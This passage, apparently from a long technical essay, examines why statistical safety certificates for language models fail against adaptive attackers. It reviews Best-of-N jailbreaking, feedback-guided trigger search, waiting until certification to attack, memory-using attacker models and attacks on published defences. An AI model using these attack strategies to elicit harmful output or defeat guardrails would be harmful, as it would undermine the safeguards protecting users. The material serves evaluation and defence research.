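Just 300 more tests of the neglected class would lower the bound for this shift to 0.22%. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, would keep the bound at the original 0.1% for any shift that adds no more than ten points to a class. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) takes a similar approach with existing tests, re-weighting the results for each class to match a model of actual use.

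These methods work only if the failure probability within each class stays the same. That is plausible for plant incidents, but much less so for a class such as "chemistry questions" when the person asking can pick the question most likely to cause a failure.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, looked instead at which parts of a program the inputs execute. In a small program with two branches of equal length, the tests sent 99% of runs down one branch. When users split their runs evenly between the branches, the bound on the failure rate rose 17-fold. When the tests were split evenly, the bound stayed the same however users divided their runs. Bishop called the assumption that failures scale with executions of the faulty code "open to challenge", because inputs can trigger a fault more often without executing that code more often. An attacker can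 choose such inputs deliberately. Language models also run much the same code for every prompt, so counting executions would do little to distinguish an attack from an ordinary question.

An attacker can make Λ as large as they like by always sending the same prompt, because Λ is then one divided by that prompt's probability in the tests. If a test generator picked 20 words independently and evenly from a vocabulary of 10,000, each prompt would have a probability of 10^−80, and Λ would be 10^80. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the bound reaches 100% at Λ = 1,000, which makes it useless. If the tests could never have produced the attacker's input, such as a string of random symbols, Λ is infinite. The actual failure rate can be as high as the bound. It reaches Λp if the failures are all among the inputs whose probability rose most, and an attacker tries to bring that about.

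The bound would survive adaptation alone. Suppose an attacker changes the distribution after every reply but can never make an input more than Λ times as likely as it was in the tests. Each attempt succeeds with probability at most Λp, and at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability at most NΛp. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) proves a related result for attackers who must stay close enough to the uniform distribution: with high probability, a larger set of independent random draws contains every input they choose. Adapting therefore achieves no more for these attackers than making many more random attempts. Users of a chat window face no such restriction, because they can type exactly the prompt they want.

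### What the replies reveal

Suppose an assistant misbehaves only when a prompt contains a hidden 20-bit trigger, such as a specific pattern of which of 20 particular words are present or absent. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, so if the test prompts contain them all equally often, the failure rate p is about one in a million. The assistant has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, which gives it a certified rate of 0.1%, roughly a thousand times its true failure rate.

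If the assistant gives the same refusal to every wrong combination, a failed attempt rules out just one possibility. Blind guessing takes about a million attempts on average, or half that if the attacker never repeats a guess. Now suppose the refusal becomes slightly longer or more hesitant as more of the bits are right. The attacker can change one bit at a time and keep each change that helps, and reaches the trigger after about 20 attempts. Less informative replies fall in between:

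| What the reply reveals after a wrong guess | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1,000,000 on average |
| Whether a chosen bit is right, but with a 25% chance of error | About 620 |
| How many of four five-bit blocks are completely right | At most 128 |
| Whether a chosen bit is right | About 20 |

The second row assumes that the attacker checks each bit 31 times and uses the majority result, which finds the whole trigger with about 97% probability.

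The failure set, p and the certified rate are the same in every row. Even a perfect measurement of p would not distinguish a system that withstands a million attempts from one that fails after 20, because the attacker relies on differences between refusals, which testers discard when they count only passes and failures. A real model's replies may not lead an attacker towards a failure as directly as these do, and only experiments can show how much they reveal.

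### When one fault is enough

Operators can also test a system to repair its faults, but they need to find those faults before attackers do. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued that they usually won't. In an extreme case from his paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), a system has a million bugs, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about once every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total, and so has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker found.

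If one hour of operation corresponds to one prompt, Anderson's system has the same 0.1% failure rate as the running example, because it has a million separate faults, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure on a given prompt. Testers who ran 3,000 prompts and fixed every fault they found would remove about three of the million.

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives an earlier version of the argument, in which Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year and Brian, the defender, for 10 million. The paper states that after a year Brian has found 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of knowing the one Paddy found. Both numbers are ten times too high for the paper's own assumptions, which give about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. The paper also has Brian finding Paddy's bug after ten years, but his chance by then is only about 10%. Paddy will have found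 around ten bugs by that point and Brian will probably know one of them, so the corrected figures strengthen Anderson's case.

His conclusion depends heavily on the premise that every bug is equally hard to find. The appendix to the 2002 paper derives a different pattern for software that has already had a lot of testing: the number of bugs with a failure rate near ε is proportional to 1/ε. Such a system has a few fairly easy bugs and a long tail of harder ones. The attacker tends to meet the easy ones first, and so does the defender. Under this pattern, if the attacker finds a bug after a hours and the defender has tested for d hours, the chance that the defender has missed it is

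a / (a + d).

If the attacker spends 1,000 hours and the defender spends a million, the defender has a 99.9% chance of already knowing the attacker's bug, compared with 0.1% in the equal-bug example.

Attackers can still have an advantage under the second pattern, but more testing reduces it. After d hours of testing and repair, the system's failure rate is about K/d, where K depends on the original quality of the code, so an attacker needs about d/K hours to find a failure. If K is 100, the attacker needs 1% of the defender's hours, and ten times as much testing makes the attack take ten times as long. With equal bugs, the defender's million hours of testing barely change the attacker's task. A certified rate limits only the combined probability of all the faults, so we cannot tell from it which pattern an assistant is closer to.

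In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson discusses further assumptions of the underlying theory, including that bugs are independent, that testers find them at random and that developers fix them at once. He cites a study of vulnerability databases by Eric Rescorla, whose data were consistent with independence. But he also gives cases where bugs were related. Memory overflows caused many flaws in operating systems, and better compilers could remove a large number of them together. Related flaws can also help attackers. In late 2000, researchers published the first attacks on the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Failures of language models also seem to come in groups, so one round of retraining might repair many of them, but an attacker who finds one may find similar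 ones by rewording the input.

The other two assumptions tend to make the defender's position look better than it is. Anderson observes that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. Repairs can also be slow. IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported it. On the other hand, if only 1% of the bugs matter for security, as the 2001 paper suggests, the attacker in the equal-bug example needs 100,000 hours instead of 1,000, though the defender's chance of having found the particular bug is still 0.1%.

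### How close the nearest failure is

An attacker who alters an existing input may need only a small change to cause a failure, because of a property called concentration of measure. Under a *product distribution*, each part of an input is drawn independently of the others, like a series of coin tosses. When there are many parts, even a very improbable set of inputs lies close to almost every input. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used concentration of measure to study classification errors for points on a high-dimensional sphere. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) obtained similar results for a wide range of spaces, including all product distributions, where they measured distance by the number of parts an attacker has to change.

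Suppose an input consists of n = 10,000 random bits and the system fails on such an input with probability one in a million. Let D be the number of bits an attacker must change in a random input to make the system fail. Changing one bit changes D by at most one, so by McDiarmid's inequality, D falls b or more below its average with probability at most e^(−2b²/n). The same bound applies to the probability that D exceeds its average by b or more.

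An input that already fails has D = 0, so it falls below the average of D by an amount equal to that average. Such inputs occur with probability one in a million, so the inequality implies that the average is at most 263. Applying the inequality again shows that D exceeds its average by 152 or more for at most 1% of inputs. So 99% of inputs lie within about 415 bit changes of a failure. That is 4% of the bits, whereas two random inputs typically differ in about half of them. A related inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues quote gives 429 bit changes instead of 415.

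The theorem proves that a failure is near but doesn't show the attacker how to find it. Finding it can be easy or hard, even when two failure sets are almost the same size. If the system fails whenever an input contains at least 5,238 ones, an attacker who knows this can simply turn zeros into ones. Suppose instead that it fails when 20 particular bits match a hidden trigger. Every input is then within 20 changes of a failure, but the attacker still needs about a million attempts if the system reveals nothing about the trigger before it fails.

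*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) went further and gave an algorithm that finds a nearby failure in any product space. The algorithm needs random samples from the distribution and a way to check whether a given input fails. It goes through the input one part at a time, repeatedly filling in the remaining parts at random to estimate how likely the finished input is to fail. If the choice of value for the current part changes that chance enough, the algorithm picks the value most likely to lead to failure. Otherwise it leaves the part alone. In an idealised version with exact estimates, the threshold is about 5% in the 10,000-bit example, and the algorithm always reaches a failure, making at most 526 changes on average.

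Feedback is essential to this method. Etesami and colleagues prove that attackers who must choose all their queries in advance can need exponentially many to find a nearby failure. The adaptive algorithm needs a number that grows only polynomially with input length and the rarity of failures. But estimating a one-in-a-million chance takes millions of queries, and the algorithm has to do that for the first bit alone. An attacker who would accept any failure could find one with about a million random draws, so the algorithm is useful mainly to someone who has to keep most of a given input. An attacker can find a 20-bit trigger in 20 attempts only if the replies reveal more than whether the system failed.

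Prompts do not follow a product distribution, because the words in a sentence depend on one another. Changing 4% of the bits that encode a text would usually turn it into gibberish. The result is also less striking if each word counts as one part, because the same calculation for 200 words drawn independently gives 59 changes, nearly a third of the prompt.

Etesami and colleagues do have a version for sequences in which each part depends on the earlier ones, as words do. The attacker replaces some parts as the sequence unfolds, and later parts depend on the replacements. The number of replacements is of the same order as before. But the finished text may have little in common with what would have appeared without them, so this version shows that small interventions can steer a text towards failure, but not that a failure lies close to a given prompt.

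### Waiting for the certificate

Attackers can also choose when to act. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an attacker who can already cause failures, for example by altering the messages an AI agent receives from its tools. The attacker waits until the system is certified before attacking.

Suppose that an unattacked system would receive its certificate after S₀ runs, that there are n runs in total, and that an attacked run fails with probability v. The first theorem states that the waiting attacker causes an expected

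v · E[max(n − S₀, 0)]

failures after certification, where E stands for the average over possible certification times. The proof is short. Before the certificate, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so certification comes at the same moment as it would have without the attacker. Every later run then fails with probability v. A cleverer evaluator cannot do better by changing the test, even by choosing tests adaptively or keeping some of them secret, since there is nothing to detect.

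A corollary gives the damage over a fixed period of use. Suppose the assistant's own failure rate is 0.001%, so that it passes 3,000 tests with probability 97%. If the certificate permits 10,000 requests without further inspection and v is 50%, the attacker adds about 4,850 failures on average. Requiring 30,000 passes would reduce this to about 3,700, but only because the assistant would then fail to earn the certificate about a quarter of the time. A v of 50% is consistent with Singh's trials on a simulated banking agent, in which attacks caused security violations in 96 of 192 tasks.

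The second theorem covers a common kind of sequential test, which grants the certificate once the evidence for a low failure rate outweighs the evidence for a high one by a set factor. The attacker's best strategy against this test is to wait until certification and then attack on every run. A failure during the assessment can never lead to earlier certification, and after certification the attacker has no reason to hold back. The proof assumes that an attack affects only the run in which it occurs, and it allows the attacker to start and stop freely.

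These results are consistent with the test's error guarantee, which limits the chance of certifying a system whose failure probability stays high throughout the assessment. The guarantee doesn't cover a system with a waiting attacker, because its failure probability does not stay high throughout. The guarantee also excludes fewer systems than it may seem to. In one of Singh's settings, the test compares a reference failure rate of 22.5% with an excluded rate of 88%. According to the paper's formula, it would eventually certify any system with a constant failure rate below about 58%.

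The first theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that the inactive attacker has no effect on anything the evaluator observes, which is stricter than requiring an unchanged failure rate. An attacker inside the system might find this hard to achieve. Outsiders who keep a working prompt to themselves until an assistant's launch meet the condition easily because they take no part in the tests. The condition fails for them only if the testers happen to try the same prompt.

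Another assumption is that the attacker can see when certification happens. A public launch makes this obvious, and Singh's experiments suggest that a much weaker signal may be enough. A language model playing the attacker saw a noisy notice before each task, which read "review" 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% afterwards. Its average estimate of the probability that certification had already happened was 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. It also caused 47% more violations than when the notices were random, although this difference is not statistically clear when Singh counts the missing results in the least favourable way.

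The assumptions that fit an ordinary assistant least well are that nobody inspects the system after certification and that nobody can withdraw the certificate. Operators can read logs, block a shared prompt or take a model offline, and each of these can end the attacker's access or reduce v. Singh proves that a monitor that can permanently stop the system can keep excess failures to roughly the square root of the number of runs, even if the attacker can see the monitor's calculations. Excess failures are those above a reference rate set in advance.

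## Experiments with repeated attempts

The simplest way to attack a system is to keep drawing prompts from one fixed distribution until something works. The bound Np on the attacker's chance of success reaches 100% long before a determined person gives up, so researchers have measured how success grows in practice. They report the *attack success rate at k*, the share of attack goals reached at least once within k attempts. The attackers in these experiments learn nothing from the replies, yet they often reach most of their goals. Their speed depends heavily on how much the goals differ in difficulty, which an average failure rate does not show.

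### Best-of-N sampling

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, turned this kind of attack into a standard experiment. For each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, they sent each model randomly altered copies until one drew a harmful reply or 10,000 attempts had failed. The alterations followed a fixed random rule, so a refusal did not affect the next attempt. A language model graded the replies, and the team checked every flagged reply by hand.

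When the team sent each request once in its original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply to 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. With altered copies, the attack success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. At 10,000 attempts, it was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but later work has used the same design and debated how the success rate rises with the number of attempts.

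Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve with a power law,

−ln(success rate at k) = a · k^(−b),

in which every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they forecast the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text prompts. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to attack.

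Randomly altering the prompt worked better than repeating it unchanged. On GPT-4o, 500 altered copies reached 56% of the goals, 22 times as many as 500 repeats of the original wording. At a temperature of 0, where a model gives nearly the same reply each time, repeating the original had almost no benefit.

The prompts that worked were often unreliable. When the team sent them again 100 times at a temperature of 1, the prompts produced a harmful reply 46% of the time on average from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time from Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is partly because a long search finds many weak prompts that happened to succeed once. Someone who copies a prompt with an elicitation probability in this range still needs only about two to seven tries on average.

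Some requests were also much harder than others, and mostly the same requests were hard for every model. The rank correlation between two models' difficulty orderings was typically 0.6 to 0.8.

### Goals of unequal difficulty

These differences in difficulty can produce a power law by themselves, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. In their model, each goal has a success probability θ that stays the same across attempts. Across goals, θ follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The mean of θ is α/(α + β), and when α is small, many goals have a θ close to zero.

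A goal survives k attempts with probability (1 − θ)^k. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of goals that an attacker has still not reached:

β/(α + β) · (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) · … · (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

Each factor is the chance that a goal which has survived so far also survives the next attempt. The factors move towards 1 because the easy goals fall early and leave the hard ones behind. For large k, the product is close to

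C · k^(−α),

where C depends on α and β but not on k. The share of surviving goals therefore follows a power law with exponent α. When the success rate is near 100%, this is almost the same as the formula that Hughes and colleagues had found by fitting curves, with b equal to α.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations, which gives an average success probability of 9.1%. But about 12% of the goals have a success probability below 0.1%, and about 11% have one above 25%. The table compares this mixture with what an analyst would predict from the average alone, treating all attempts as independent.

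| Attempts per goal | Success rate if goals differ (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Prediction from a single rate of 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | practically 100% |

The analyst's calculation gives every attempt on every goal a 9.1% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. In the mixture, after 99 failed attempts on a goal, the next attempt has a 0.4% chance of success. To succeed on 99% of the goals, an attacker would need 49 attempts per goal under the single rate and about 370,000 under the mixture.

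Attempts at the same goal are thus correlated inputs, even though they are independent once the goal is fixed. The correlation ρ between two attempts at one goal is 1/(α + β + 1), or 0.19 here, and it lowers the success rates in the mixture.

The single rate gives the right prediction for an attacker who picks a new random goal for every attempt and accepts any success. That attacker succeeds within 100 attempts with probability 99.99%, while an attacker who pursues one particular goal, picked at random from the same list, succeeds with probability 74%. An operator who knows the average failure rate exactly still has to decide which kind of attacker to plan for.

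The beta model implies that an attacker will eventually achieve every goal, because no goal has a success probability of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues extend the model so that a fixed share of goals can never be achieved, and the curve levels off below 100%. The two versions are hard to tell apart in practice, because a goal that would be achieved once in a million attempts looks impossible in an experiment with 10,000.

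### Forecasts from a hundred attempts

The beta model lets an evaluator forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts per goal after making only 100. The evaluator counts the successes for each goal, estimates α and β from the counts, and multiplies the share of goals with no successes by (100/1,000)^α. In the example, 26.4% of the goals have no successes after 100 attempts. With α = 0.4 the multiplier is 0.398, so the model forecasts that 10.5% will have none after 1,000 attempts. The true value is 10.6%.

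Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two target models and two automatic judges. Their abstract gives the average error as 1.66 percentage points, which matches the average across the twelve combinations in their results table, but their introduction gives 1.25. The worst forecast was 82.5%, when the observed rate was 88.6%.

For comparison, a method that extrapolates each goal separately from its own observed success rate was off by 12.04 points on average. It assumes that a goal with no successes in 100 attempts will never be achieved, so it tends to forecast too little success. Pooling all the attempts into one rate tends to forecast too much. The beta model does better because it estimates how many of the goals with no successes so far are difficult rather than impossible.

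The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt than prompts from a model trained to write attacks. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken the trained model's prompts, and at 1,000 they led by 93% to 75%. A test with one attempt per goal would have ranked the two attacks incorrectly for anyone facing a persistent attacker.

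### Is it really a power law?

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the exponent is constant. His model borrows from the physics of particles escaping over barriers. For forecasting, the main difference is that the logarithms of the success probabilities are approximately normally distributed across goals. This distribution has far fewer extremely hard goals than a beta distribution. The goals that have resisted every attempt therefore disappear faster and faster as attempts accumulate, and the exponent rises slowly with k.

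To test this, he attacked five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 requests from AdvBench. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Of the requests that had resisted all earlier attempts, 40% would still resist after ten times as many attempts if the exponent were 0.4, compared with 1% if it were 2.

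On two of the models, he fitted both laws to the first 100 attempts and forecast the share of survivors after up to 10,000 attempts. His law's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The beta model's forecasts were off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and almost 2 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

Biroli also argues that the curve eventually becomes exponential, as an earlier report found, because the list of goals is finite. After enough attempts, only the hardest goal is left, and the average survival follows that goal's exponential curve, (1 − θ)^k, whatever law holds for goals in general. When he repeated the calculation with more goals, the change came later, as this explanation predicts. The far end of the curve is even less certain for AdvBench, because it contains near-duplicates and so may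 have fewer distinct hard goals than it appears to.

The older forecasts give his argument some support. If the exponent is rising, a method that assumes it is constant should underestimate success at large k. Nine of the twelve forecasts in Feng and colleagues' results table are too low, and two are too high. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also too low for the most vulnerable models. This doesn't settle which distribution is right, especially because most of the attempts in Biroli's experiments used random variation that only someone running the model themselves could apply. But a defender who extrapolates with a fixed exponent should expect any error to be an underestimate of the attacker's success, probably by a few percentage points for a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000.

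### Forecasting the most effective prompt

At large k, the success rate depends on the goals that are hardest to reach. An operator may also want to know how well the most effective prompt found by a large number of users will work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from a test that has not yet produced any failures.

If 900 queries produce no failure, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate, which would allow about 300 failures in the next 90,000 queries. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same queries by measuring each query's elicitation probability. A query that the model nearly always refuses could have an elicitation probability of one in a hundred or one in a million, and a single refusal isn't enough to tell which.

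They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line for the highest scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. One query in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failures.

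For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team used a much smaller sample to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 of these queries. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all sample sizes, including samples of only 100, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten most dangerous.

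A factor of ten is a wide margin, since forecasts of 0.1% and 10% both count as accurate when the true value is 1%. Most of the forecasts concern the probability that the model produces one specific harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole replies and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most effective query would work more than half the time.

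All of these forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues state both conditions and leave changes in the distribution to later work. Their method addresses one weakness of a clean test, its small size, but still assumes that the distribution stays the same, and people who search for failures are the most likely to violate that assumption.

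### A certified guardrail under repeated attempts

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certified a guardrail and then attacked it repeatedly. A guardrail is a filter that decides whether a request or a reply may pass. Theirs was a general-purpose language model with written instructions to answer "block" or "allow". They searched for instructions that let through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate, the share of attacks that the guardrail allows, below a chosen limit with 90% confidence.

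The team randomly split each collection of examples into three parts, used to write the instructions, certify them and run a final test. On BIPIA, a public collection of texts with hidden malicious instructions, the certification part contained 903 attacks. A simple procedure wrote 20 candidate instructions and calculated a Clopper-Pearson bound for each. Testing 20 candidates gives 20 chances of a lucky result, so the procedure allowed each bound only one twentieth of the total 10% chance of error. To be certified at a limit of 10%, a candidate could miss at most about 7% of the 903 attacks.

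A more elaborate procedure repeatedly rewrote the instructions using earlier certification results, which it received through a mechanism that limits the information revealed about the certification data. It found certifiable instructions in all twelve settings where attacks were hidden in inputs, while the simple procedure failed in four of them.

The certificates held on fresh random data. The two procedures produced 20 certified guardrails for inputs and four for outputs, and all 24 stayed within their limits on the final test. The team then drew 50 new random splits of BIPIA and ran the elaborate procedure on each. At a limit of 20%, it certified instructions on 49 splits, and all 49 met the limit. At 30%, it certified instructions on all 50, and all 50 met the limit. The splits overlapped because they came from one pool of examples, but the result is still comfortably better than the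 guaranteed 90%.

For the repeated attack, the team took 30 attacks from the BIPIA test data, prepared random variants of each, and tested every guardrail on the same variants. An attack succeeded if the guardrail allowed at least one of its variants. Two sets of uncertified instructions, produced by ordinary optimisation methods, missed 80% of the attacks, one by 40 attempts and the other by 100. The instructions certified at 10% missed at most 7% over all 100 attempts.

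Jawad and colleagues say that a certificate does not protect against repeated attempts. The guarantee covers only single attempts drawn from the certification distribution, and they call the repeated attack a diagnostic. The sample is also small. The reported 7% is two of 30 attacks, and two failures in 30 independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 20% at 95% confidence. The experiment therefore does not show that the rate at 100 attempts is below 10%, even for this one set of variants.

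The comparison cannot separate the effect of the certificate from that of strictness either. On single attempts, the uncertified guardrails missed 37% and 33% of the test attacks, and the certified one missed 2%. But the certified guardrail also allowed only 58% of the harmless inputs, while the other two allowed 88% and 90%. A guardrail that blocked everything would miss no attacks, regardless of the number of attempts. A fairer test would compare certified and uncertified instructions that block equally often.

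The low rate shows that the attempts were strongly correlated. If the guardrail had missed each variant independently with a probability of 2%, it would have allowed at least one of 100 variants for 87% of the attacks. It seems instead to have blocked nearly all variants of most attacks. This guardrail ran at a temperature of 0, so an attacker could gain little by sending the same text again. A guardrail that sampled its verdicts might have blocked a text at first and allowed it on a later attempt.

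### What counts as a success

A success curve includes the judge's mistakes, which accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random, a system that never fails will appear to fail on 63% of the goals within 100 attempts.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, repeating each one 100 times in its original wording. A check for typical refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests. A language model that also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing counted a success on 25. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Neither count is a reliable measure of harm, because the team did not compare the judges with human verdicts on the same replies.

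When the team made each request only once, neither judge counted any successes. Zero successes on 50 independent requests supports an upper bound of 5.8% on the single-attempt failure rate, which is consistent with a 50% success rate at 100 attempts.

A human check of 500 replies in Biroli's study gives an idea of how large the automatic judges' errors can be. On one model, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful flags, and with 79% of a stricter judge's. Biroli's forecasts worked about equally well with either judge, which is reassuring about the shape of the curve, but its height depends partly on the judge.

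The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how often published attacks still counted as successful when a judge had to return a harmful verdict ten times in a row. The success rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop vanished when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. Repeating an attack with a different random seed changed most results by up to 20 points, but that test used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict shifts the rate by ten points. The success rates that two papers report for Best-of-N could differ by as much as 30 points because of a setting that neither paper discloses.

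Requiring success on every attempt is much stricter than requiring it once. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one half succeeds at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time, but succeeds on all ten only 0.1% of the time. The stricter standard is useful for checking whether a published prompt works reliably. One real success is enough for an operator worried about a single leaked recipe.

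Comparisons between attack methods also mean little unless each method gets the same number of attempts. On one small model, Nguyen and colleagues found that one method led another by 32 points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 points when both were limited to five replies per goal. They had also changed how the first method searched, so the limit may account for only part of the reversal.

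*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success rate for repeated attempts is meaningful only if the attempts genuinely differ from one another. The rate also applies only to the distribution that produced the attempts. Feng and colleagues ran three attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini, none of which changed its approach after a refusal. With the same goals and the same judge, the methods reached 75%, 93% and almost 100% of the goals at 1,000 attempts. An operator who had measured only the weakest method would have expected attacks to fail on a quarter of the goals.

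## Experiments with attackers who adapt

In the experiments described so far, attackers kept sending inputs from the same distribution, whatever the system replied. Adaptive attackers learn from the replies or study the defence beforehand. In controlled tests, they have broken defences that stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list. Most published measures show recent models becoming much harder to attack, but each measured rate depends on the attacker used, and another attacker may get a very different rate from the same model.

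### What an attacker gains from memory

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set language models against one another in 21 simulated tasks, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacking model controls one part of the input, for instance one customer's ticket, and tries to make the defending model produce a forbidden output. A program checks each reply. The attacker has up to 15 attempts and can see its earlier inputs, the replies and the program's verdicts. The defender starts a new conversation for each attempt.

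Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, in 945 attack campaigns. On the first attempt, the success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, it rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and it was still rising at the last attempt. Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in the abstract they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

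These figures alone don't show that learning helped, because even an attacker who learns nothing is more likely to succeed in 15 attempts than in one. Only three of the 945 campaigns, or 0.3%, succeeded at the first attempt. At that rate, the bound Np implies that 15 attempts of the same kind would succeed in at most 4.8% of campaigns, well below the 11.4% observed. But three successes are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a first-attempt rate of 0.8%, which would raise the bound to 12.3%.

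A separate experiment on three of the tasks isolated the effect of memory. Attackers who could see what had happened in earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 campaigns. Attackers who also had 15 attempts but no memory succeeded in none, which supports an upper bound of 8.0% on their success rate. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference remains large without them. Some of the gain may come from avoiding repetition, since the attackers without memory could not see their own earlier inputs either, and a language model that receives the same instructions 15 times will probably write similar attacks.

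Memory also helped the defender. In another experiment on three tasks, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could see the earlier attempts. An ordinary chat user can avoid this by opening a new conversation, so an operator would benefit only if the service tracked attempts across conversations.

Successful attacks were fairly specific to the model they were developed against. Jain and colleagues replayed the input sequences from 62 successful campaigns, unchanged, against all three models. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the original target and in 12% against the other two. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A fixed list of attacks collected from other models can therefore make a new model look much safer than it is.

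The choice of attacker mattered at least as much as the choice of defender. Across all defenders, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its campaigns as the attacker, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. The differences were larger in a follow-up with 20 campaigns per pair, in which the attacker tried to get a research paper accepted. Against Gemini as the defender, GPT-5.4 never succeeded, Opus succeeded 11 times and a second copy of Gemini succeeded 15 times. An evaluator who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have seen no failures and could have reported an upper bound of 13.9% on Gemini's failure rate, even though Gemini failed in 75% of campaigns against its own copy.

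Even the ranking of the defenders depends on what counts as a failure. Jain and colleagues' main check leaves out some appearances of protected text, such as those inside a refusal. A broader check that counts them raises the failure rate from 7.9% to 15.2% for Opus and from 9.5% to 10.8% for GPT-5.4, which reverses their order.

### Twelve defences that had looked nearly perfect

Jain and colleagues also tested a defence that consisted of a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Successful campaigns fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. On two tasks in which attackers forged claims of authority, successes dropped from 23 of 90 to none. On a task that involved protecting a previous user's password, they stayed at 18 of 45. Papers on defences often report much lower attack success rates, close to zero.

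In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported such near-zero rates for most of them. Some of the defences are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page.

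Nasr and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, used several kinds of attack. One uses the model's internal calculations to decide which words to change, another trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and a third rewrites the most promising attempts. All three repeatedly try inputs, score the results and use the scores to produce better inputs. People also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

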